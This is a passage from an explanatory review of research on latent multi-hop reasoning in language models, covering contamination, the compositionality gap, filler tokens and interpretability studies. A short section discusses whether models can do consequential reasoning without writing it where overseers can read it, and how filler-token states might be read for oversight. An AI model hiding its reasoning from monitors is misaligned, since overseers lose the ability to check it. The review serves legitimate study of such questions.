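| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Nobody can reliably guess the exact ending of a mathematics problem, so many of the MATH-500 problems must have been in Qwen's training data. A general sense of how such problems end would also have helped Qwen with the newer LiveMathBench problems. But a model that has recalled a question could still work out the answer, so the second row alone doesn't show that Qwen had stored the answers.

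Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 scores even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result and found that random rewards gave Llama little or no benefit. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems.

Their explanation is that random rewards can strengthen an answer that the model already strongly favours. The training method corrects a token's probability if an update changes it by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 85% can't rise by that much, because it would pass 100%. Only falls trigger a correction, which pushes the probability back up. Stored answers would benefit most because they start with high probabilities. But contamination did not account for everything Qwen could do. After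 training with correct rewards, Qwen did better on the new problems than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, which Llama failed to do.

Estimates for other benchmarks depend heavily on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* examines 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. A web search found 13.8% of them online together with the answer, while a test of whether six models could fill in hidden text flagged 72.5%. The higher figure probably overstates memorisation, because part of that test hides one word of the question, which a competent model can often guess from the rest of the sentence. Reproducing a hidden wrong answer option word for word is better evidence, and the models did this 14.2% of the time on average.

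*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 19 code benchmarks. It changed prompts by small, increasing amounts and measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a programming benchmark in its training data, whereas QwenCoder's mostly stayed below 0.4. But sensitivity was unexpectedly low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers had widely suspected of leaking into training data.

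Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from those two benchmarks. However, a model can also answer correctly from memory after small changes to a question, and a model that has memorised nothing can fail after such changes.

### Models with open training data

Most tracing work on open training data uses the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the whole corpus. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's accuracy on material inside and outside its training data. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 90.1% of the GSM8K problems it had trained on and 87.6% of those in the test set. It scored 82% and 83% on two other sets of similar problems. It scored only 72% on a different set of mathematics problems it had trained on, so a problem's difficulty seems to have mattered more than whether the model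 had seen it.

For factual questions, accuracy fell from 80–83% on seen material to about 44% on unseen material, where guessing would give 25%. The test's design partly explains this drop, because the unseen questions were about events after the model's release, and Ye and colleagues had removed any that the models could already answer in an open-ended format. The small drop in mathematics is more informative, and it supports Ruis and colleagues' view that solving such problems depends less on having seen the particular answer.

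Evidence from tracing the text of solutions is more mixed. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which searches 4.6 trillion training tokens within seconds for passages that exactly match a model's output. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the search found one line of its working, a calculation of the 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the fine-tuning data. A model can thus reuse a familiar calculation to solve a different problem, though the developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

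Exact matching also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short, common fragments to match, so OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for association within the written reasoning of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. For each token, they checked whether the model preferred, among its 20 most likely choices, those that most often follow the same preceding words in the training data. They made similar comparisons with words from the question and from earlier in the answer. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the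 training data.

For up to 67% of wrong tokens, the words just before the token were the most strongly associated with it of the three sources. The figure counts only which source scored highest, and the scores are correlations, so it doesn't show that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual problems. This suggests that familiar word patterns help a model carry out a procedure when they fit the problem and mislead it when they don't, which qualifies the conclusion that mathematical reasoning is unlike retrieval.

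A test question that counts as unseen because its exact text is missing from the training data may still appear there in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for reworded versions of test problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these for CodeForces and almost none for MBPP.

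Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning. The 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each of these puzzles, roughly the rate the researchers had estimated for real data. Accuracy on the other half of the benchmark was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the rewritten puzzles, even though the models had seen no versions of the puzzles in that half.

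Stored answers can't explain this improvement, but it didn't extend far. In separate experiments with Olmo 3, training on MuSR puzzles raised MuSR scores by about 20 points but left scores on a related detective benchmark unchanged. That comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective benchmark both before and after training. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised its score on another programming test from 55% to 67%. Still, a model can learn a procedure that works for one kind of problem and helps little with others. Ruis and colleagues' correlations fit this, since a document's influence was similar across different slope questions but mostly not across different kinds of mathematics.

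## Combining known facts without writing anything down

A question that joins two unrelated facts can help test whether a model is only retrieving answers, because the training data may contain no document with the whole answer. One page gives the inventor Nikola Tesla's age at death, and another lists the chemical elements by number, but few people have had a reason to ask which element's atomic number matches that age. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that answers "radon" without writing any intermediate steps has probably combined the two facts inside the network.

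Such tests use real facts that models learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues found that models are much worse at combining invented facts learned through fine-tuning.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. It counts only the two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts:

gap = (both facts known, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts known)

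Suppose a model faces 100 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 60 of them. If it answers 36 of those 60 correctly, the gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions don't count toward the gap, but a correct answer to one of them suggests a guess or a shortcut, because the model lacked at least one of the facts it was meant to combine.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The larger models knew more single facts and answered more two-hop questions, but the share of two-hop questions they missed despite knowing both facts stayed at about 40%. Larger models seemed to know more without being better at combining what they knew.

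Later models did somewhat better. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks. In one, the model had to give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. In another, it had to add 100 to a number and double the result. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and an instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion weights.

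GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while the reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%. But o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so its score doesn't measure latent reasoning. It does show that some of the gap can remain even when a model can write out its reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions, so a single figure for a model's compositionality gap is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. Across a larger set of tasks, the gap for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights ranged from 20% to 100%. The prompts also gave ten examples without stating the task, so the model may have failed some questions because it didn't work out what to do. The literature review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two-hop failures as unstable across domains and settings.

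### Removing the shortcuts

Shortcuts can make the gap look smaller than it is. In the example with 60 usable questions, suppose that 24 of the 36 correct answers came from association, because the first and last items often appear together in the training text. The model then combined facts in only 12 of the 60 cases. The measured gap is still 40%, but the model failed to combine the facts 80% of the time. Asking for the single facts doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the model knows both facts even when it answers without using them.

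To exclude such cases, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES, keeping only questions for which their search found no document mentioning both the subject and the answer. They also chose relations and facts that offered few shortcuts, and removed questions that a model might get right by guessing or by matching part of the question to an answer.

The best models combined the facts in about 80% of the remaining questions when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. Both figures count only questions whose separate facts the model knew. The models did much better when they could write out the steps.

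Part of the difference seems to arise at the first hop. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge more often on the kinds of question they answered well. On many year questions, the model may never work out the year, or may work it out too late for the remaining layers to use it.

That does not explain why years are harder. One possible reason is that people write so often about countries' capitals, currencies and anthems that the training text contains many examples of going from a country to a fact about it. Fewer sentences go from the number 1984 to the host of that year's Olympics, and the number also appears with thousands of unrelated events. The first hop may also be easier for countries, because the name of a person or a university often hints at a country, whereas nothing in the name "Scarlett Johansson" hints that she was born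 in 1984.

If hints of this kind matter, some of the 80% may still come from association. The name of a French university could make a model more likely to produce anything French, including the national anthem, even if no document mentions both the university and the anthem. Whether that counts as finding the bridge entity "France" depends partly on definition. Such association is less likely to help with the year questions, which the models of 2024 almost always failed.

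### Chains of arbitrary numbers

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results from a new set of questions about natural facts. Instead of searching documents for names that appear together, he made the connections so arbitrary that the training text was unlikely to contain them. Most of the questions work by passing a whole number from one fact to the next:

- The first question produces a number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or how many representatives a US state has in the House.
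- The next question uses that number. It may ask which element has that atomic number, which state was the 35th to join the union, or who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number.
- A further hop may ask for the state's motto or flower, or for the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born.

To answer one three-hop question, the model has to find Michael Faraday's age at death, add it to 1900, find who won the Oscar for best actor for a film released in that year, and then find the actor's year of birth.

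Greenblatt designed the templates so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears so often with "Andrew Johnson" that asking for that president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question than a two-hop one. Missing knowledge can't explain much of the failure, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

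The table shows how often three models were right when they had to answer immediately. "Filler" means the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

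The drop from two hops to three is about what we would expect if errors accumulated. A two-hop question requires the model to join facts once, and Gemini 3 Pro with filler managed that 60% of the time. If a second join were equally hard, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the three-hop questions, and it answered 34%. By the same reasoning, it should answer about 22% of the four-hop questions, well above chance, but it answered fewer. The calculation is rough because the hops differ in difficulty, but it suggests that Gemini reached some limit on the number of steps, perhaps because it ran out of layers.

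Greenblatt is less certain about Gemini's scores than about the others. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This might have lowered the scores, or raised them if the model sometimes reasoned and the service he used failed to return the text. He puts the chance that such hidden reasoning led to a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, because hidden written reasoning should have helped there too.

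How well a model knows the facts also seems to matter, not just whether it knows them. On a subset of questions about facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4 with filler scored 52%, compared with 31% on the full set. But Gemini's score fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini recalls award winners unusually readily, and the subset left out questions about them.

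A related experiment tests combining facts separately from chaining them. In January 2023 another researcher, Leo Gao, predicted that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without a chain of thought. His test was to ask for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Because one published question proves little, Greenblatt also wrote a set of similar sums. Opus 4.5 answered 86% correctly when the prompt repeated the question, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% correctly with filler.

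He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. That adds just one lookup, but Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7% and Gemini's to 36%. In the original sums, the network can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them, but the extra lookup can't begin until the addition is done. Models of this generation could thus combine facts quite well when the lookups ran in parallel, but much less well when each step needed the result of the previous one.

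Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts from memory. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the tables, the task requires only matching strings of text, but the model still has to use one result to find the next.

Small models can't reliably combine two facts even when both are in the text they're given. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights on seven sentences about three people. The models had to follow a link and then find a birth year. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better than guessing. They scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came with the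 question. So a model that can find each fact separately can't necessarily use one to find the other.

### Why meaningless text helps

The numbers from 1 to 300 in Greenblatt's prompts are *filler tokens*, which contain no information about the problem. The prompt supplies them, so the model can't use them to write down an intermediate result. But the network can do extra computation on the question at each filler token and use the results at later tokens.

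Filler doesn't add layers, so it can't increase the maximum number of sequential steps the network can carry out. It may let the network attempt the same lookup at several positions, or do different ones at different positions.

Repeating the question works about as well for many models. Attention only covers earlier words, so the network processes the first words of a question without information about the last ones. In a second copy, every word can draw on the complete question, which may be one reason repetition helps.

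Early models did not benefit from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 performed the same on common benchmarks with or without it. Greenblatt tested models on mathematics problems and found that Claude 3 Opus (2024) was the first to improve measurably with filler or repetition.

Filler seems to help because of the extra tokens themselves, rather than because it hints, for example, that the question is hard and deserves a careful answer. Greenblatt found that adding filler numbers raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The score barely changed when he deleted the sentence explaining the filler's purpose, or when he described the numbers as distractors. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting.

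Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used two-hop questions, such as one asking for the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses filler to work on what it has already read.

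Because the weights are public, the researchers could also examine what the network computes at the filler tokens. For sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they could often read the first number from the network's internal state at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them, which is the failure the compositionality gap is meant to measure.

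To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the internal states at the filler tokens from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th when the model's possible next tokens were ranked by probability, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The computation at the filler tokens therefore affects the answer, but the model also uses other parts of the prompt.

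### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts he wrote himself. He instructed the models to give their final answer in the first token, without any working. He ran each prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of them.

Four of the prompts are increasingly difficult versions of the same question. The easiest starts from Belgrade, whose international airport bears an inventor's name. The model must count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each harder version replaces the starting point with a description that the model has to work out first.

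| Starting point | Extra step compared with the row above | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | None | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | Find the national capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | Find the longest river through the city | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | Find the city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Even the easiest version requires the model to identify the inventor, count the letters in the surname and find the element. Starting from Ulm adds two more steps, but Astra still succeeded in most attempts. Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

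The ladder is limited evidence, partly because the sample is small. The difference between 70% and 62% is four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The 20% in the last row is four correct answers out of 20. Most surnames have between four and eight letters, so a model that recognised the form of the question and guessed a plausible length might be right about one time in five. Astra's result in that row is therefore weak evidence that it completed the whole chain. Repeating one prompt also measures how reliably a model answers that question, which may not be typical of others.

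The difference between the models' scores is harder to dismiss. Subramani made up many of the questions himself, so the models are unlikely to have stored the answers, and a lucky guess about surname lengths can't account for scores of 100% against 30% or 70% against 0%. He accepts that Astra may have skipped a step on some questions but thinks this unlikely for most of them. He suspects that Astra's looped design, which sends the internal state through the same layers more than once, accounts for some of the gain.

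A larger set of tests supports the comparison. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought) covers 37 benchmarks. On one that requires a chain of lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, including on chains as long as ten hops. Astra's perfect score and its failures on Subramani's questions suggest that the number of hops alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because difficulty also depends on what each hop requires.

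Astra's abilities were also uneven. It scored 100% on a test of causal reasoning, up from 44% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. Yet it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 24% of the crossword clues. Adding 500 filler tokens still raised its 77% score on competition mathematics by 12 points, but adding ten lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

The post also estimates a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes. For Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

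That range depends on the strong assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. These were added because Astra did so well on the existing benchmarks that they no longer set a useful upper limit. Fitting the real data alone gave a higher estimate, a horizon of two and a half hours. Critics replied that Astra might well succeed on some of the two-hour tasks. Astra is clearly an improvement over GPT-5.5, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

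Balesni and colleagues examined the hope that if models can't combine even two facts without writing, the far more complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm may also have to appear in their written text, where people can read it. GPT-4's score of 9.7% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions gave this inference some support, but Astra's better results weaken it considerably. However, Subramani points out that Astra still fails on questions that people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes. A half-hour time horizon, averaged over many kinds of task, therefore doesn't mean that Astra can carry out every half-hour plan without writing.

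## What happens inside the network during a two-hop question

Accuracy scores can show that a model probably combined two facts, but not how it did so. Khandelwal and Pavlick write a two-hop question as g(f(x)). In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", x is the song, f finds its performer and g finds that person's spouse. Researchers have to examine the network's internal states to find out whether it computes f(x), which is John Lennon, before it answers "Yoko Ono".

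If the model takes the two-step route, a single forward pass should contain four stages:

1. At the word "Imagine", the network looks up the performer, and its internal state there comes to represent Lennon.
2. Attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where the answer has to appear.
3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse.
4. The final layer turns the result into the first token of "Yoko Ono".

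### Separate evidence for each lookup

At every token position, the network keeps a vector that each layer reads and adds to. After the final layer, it multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this last step early, to a vector from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the middle layer's vector, norm rescales it, W is the matrix that produces the scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. If "John" gets a high probability at the word "Imagine", the layer probably holds information about Lennon.

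Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used this method on three Llama 2 models, with 45,595 questions of 52 kinds. One example was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test whether a model finds the singer, they compared this question with one that names "Thriller" instead. If it does, the score for "Stevie" should be higher when the song is "Superstition". The score was higher in up to 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion weights and up to 78% for the one with 70 billion, compared with 50% by chance.

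To test the other lookup, the researchers shifted the vector slightly in the direction that most raises the score for "Stevie", and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in at most 61% to 65% of cases, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

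These figures count how often a score moved in the right direction, however slightly, so they overstate how often the model looked up the singer. If the score always rose when the model did so, and otherwise rose half the time by chance, 71% would mean lookups in only about 42% of the questions. The 71% also came from the small model's final layer, which is too late for the name to affect processing at the last word. But the test examined one layer at a time, so it could miss lookups spread over several.

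Results also varied widely by type of question. When the question went from a national anthem to its country and then to that country's president, each test succeeded in more than 80% of cases in all three models. This fits the earlier finding that models combine facts much better when the bridge entity is a country. If larger models get better at finding the bridge entity but not at using it, that could help explain why the compositionality gap stayed at about 40% as GPT-3 models grew.

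### When the bridge comes too late

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, because a vector there isn't yet in the format the final layer uses. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on Patchscopes, which gets the model itself to describe what a vector encodes. They took a vector from the two-hop question and substituted it for the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then continued with "John Lennon", they counted the vector as encoding him.

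To remove shortcuts, the researchers deleted part of each question, leaving a fragment such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped any question that a model could still answer from the fragment. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

The table shows the average layer at which each item first became readable. The bridge columns refer to the end of the description ("Imagine") and the answer column to the last word of the question.

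| Model | Layers | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question failed | Answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the description before the answer appeared at the last word. Among correctly answered questions, the method found the bridge in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

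To test whether information moved between the two positions, the researchers stopped the last word from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time. If the answer changed, those layers had carried information needed to produce it. Using this test and two ways of reading the states, they detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

This order suggests how a model can store both facts and still fail the two-hop question. A network stores a fact in the weights of particular layers. Suppose Lennon's marriage is stored in layers 8 to 15 of 32, but information about Lennon reaches the last word only at layer 18. By then, the layers that store the marriage have already run. The model can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name is in the text and the lookup can start in the early layers.

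Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with *back-patching*. They ran the question once, saved the vector from a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. Some of the layers therefore processed the vector a second time, as they do by design in a looped transformer. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which of the two positions they patched.

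Those percentages are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice. The researchers counted a failure as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. Any one combination would repair fewer failures, and some of the repairs may be due to chance.

The table also only partly supports the idea that the bridge itself appears late. It appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. In all the Llama models, patching the last word repaired more failures than patching the description, so these models may often fail after they have found the bridge. Pan and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which the bridge entity stays so prominent in the upper layers that it outweighs the right answer.

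### Two routes to Austin

In *activation patching*, researchers replace one of a model's internal states with one from another input. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of intervention to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Researchers first traced how the network names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a simplified copy of the network built from 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. In the trace, "Dallas" activates the Texas features, while "capital" separately activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these features favour "Austin".

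The researchers then tested the trace on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. The two parts of the question had separate effects, as the trace predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's Texas features with California features, which they found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it must have used the inserted California features to find the capital.

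The trace also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. This is association in the sense used here, and it probably exists because the two cities often appear in the same texts. Both routes add to the score for "Austin", and the model outputs the token with the highest total.

Suppose the route through Texas adds 5 points to Austin's score and the direct connection adds 2. If the experimenter replaces Texas with California, Sacramento gets the 5 points and Austin keeps its 2, so the answer changes even though the direct connection is still active. The result therefore shows that the direct connection alone didn't produce "Austin", though it may have contributed. The experiment doesn't show how much each route contributed, because it suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them.

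A single correct answer can thus come from both compositional reasoning and association. The more familiar the pair of cities, the more the direct connection might contribute, from nothing to enough to produce the answer on its own.

### Swapping the bridge in newer models

A single prompt can't show how common the two-step route is. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, reports a larger test on newer Claude models. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, an improved version of the logit lens:

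p = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The added matrix J measures how a small change to this layer's vector affects the final layer's vectors, on average over 1,000 texts. It converts the middle layer's vector into the final layer's format. If J left the vector unchanged, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the vectors with the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new bridge in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

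The Anthropic researchers tested whether the swap inserts the answer directly, which could happen if the vector for "spider" already contains a trace of "8". They swapped either the bridge or the answer at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting an answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the bridge before it had computed the answer.

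The 30% to 46% of trials that failed aren't necessarily cases of association. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the vector it assigns to a concept may not match the one the network uses.

The same work shows that reading a state isn't enough to tell whether the model is using it for the task. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 represented the word "Spanish" whether it had to name a famous author in that language or continue the text. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in both cases. The author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The lens alone would have shown "Spanish" in both tasks, but not that it affected only one of the answers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that the method finds variables but reveals little about how the network computes them.

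Brauer and colleagues studied longer chains by giving DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, and found the chain's values inside the network. In a simplified version of one problem, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The chain of values is 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. When the model answered immediately, values from earlier in the chain appeared in earlier layers at the answer position. With filler tokens, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it.

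They also copied the filler-token states between 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values. The answer changed in 35% of cases but became the other problem's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes were errors. This intervention is much less precise than changing Texas to California.

The readings may be useful for oversight even if the mechanism isn't fully understood. Brauer and colleagues extracted the 50 most strongly represented tokens from the filler and asked other language models to pick out the intermediate values. The best model recovered 82% to 94% of them. However, these tasks had clear intermediate values, and a plan or a motive may be harder to recognise in a list of tokens.

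### Answers that appear before their bridges

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged the idea that networks resolve hops in order through successive layers. They used Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE in two fairly small models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They kept only questions for which the model knew every fact and gave the right final answer.

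The table gives their results for Llama 3. The layer numbers are averages, and the last column counts only questions in which both items were readable at some layer.

| Hops | First layer with the first bridge, at the end of the subject | First layer with the final answer, at the last word | Questions in which the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
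| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On two-hop questions, the order on average matches what Biran and colleagues found, although more than a third of individual questions reverse it. On four-hop questions, the final answer usually becomes readable before the first bridge. This couldn't happen if each step began only after the previous one finished and the method detected every item as soon as it appeared.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related items at once, with varying strength, and that attention in later layers picks out the one that answers the question. The words near the end of a question can bring the answer to mind, so to speak, before the network has worked through the chain. In simplified form, they write the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes:

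P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(every step succeeds) + P(direct) × P(direct recall succeeds)

They also include a term for other routes, such as direct recall, which could matter more in longer chains. As an invented example, suppose the stepwise route has a weight of 0.6 and each step succeeds 80% of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds half the time. With two hops, the stepwise route contributes 0.6 × 0.8², or about 0.38, and direct recall contributes 0.20. With four hops, the stepwise contribution falls to about 0.25 while direct recall stays at 0.20, so direct recall's share of the total rises from 34% to 45%.

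Liu and colleagues also suggest that back-patching works because inserting a later state into an early layer strengthens the recall of the answer there, whereas Biran and colleagues think it gives the network time to finish the second lookup. Back-patching would repair failures under either explanation, so its success doesn't favour one over the other.

The evidence for the inversion is weaker in some respects than it looks in the table. In GPT-J, the final answer did not appear before the first bridge on average for any number of hops. Patchscopes produces fairly random text from the earliest layers, which can include a common name, such as a country, that matches by chance. When the researchers filtered out the less relevant text, the order remained reversed on Llama 3's four-hop questions, but one filter shrank the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

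An early answer may also have little effect on the output. Liu and colleagues disturbed the internal states at different positions to see which mattered. In GPT-J, the early layers at the last few words mattered more than the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, which answered far more questions correctly, those layers mattered much less than the subject. Early recall thus seems to influence the weaker model's answers more.

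The results do refute the idea that every bridge must be readable before any later item. Some of Biran and colleagues' own averages already didn't fit it. At the last word, the answer became readable before the bridge did in three of their six models, though still after the bridge had become readable at the description.

But the results don't refute stepwise processing, because a network can form an early guess by association while also looking up the facts in sequence, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes to Austin. Some of the early answers may be such guesses, since a model that knows each individual fact can still take a shortcut. The swaps in the Claude models are stronger evidence about what causes an answer, and they show that the answer often depends on the bridge. However, those experiments used two-hop prompts, where inversion is least common, so direct recall may matter more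 in longer chains.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A network can look up a stored fact only in the layers that hold it. This limit doesn't apply when the prompt states both facts, because attention can retrieve them from the text, but models can still fail for a different reason.

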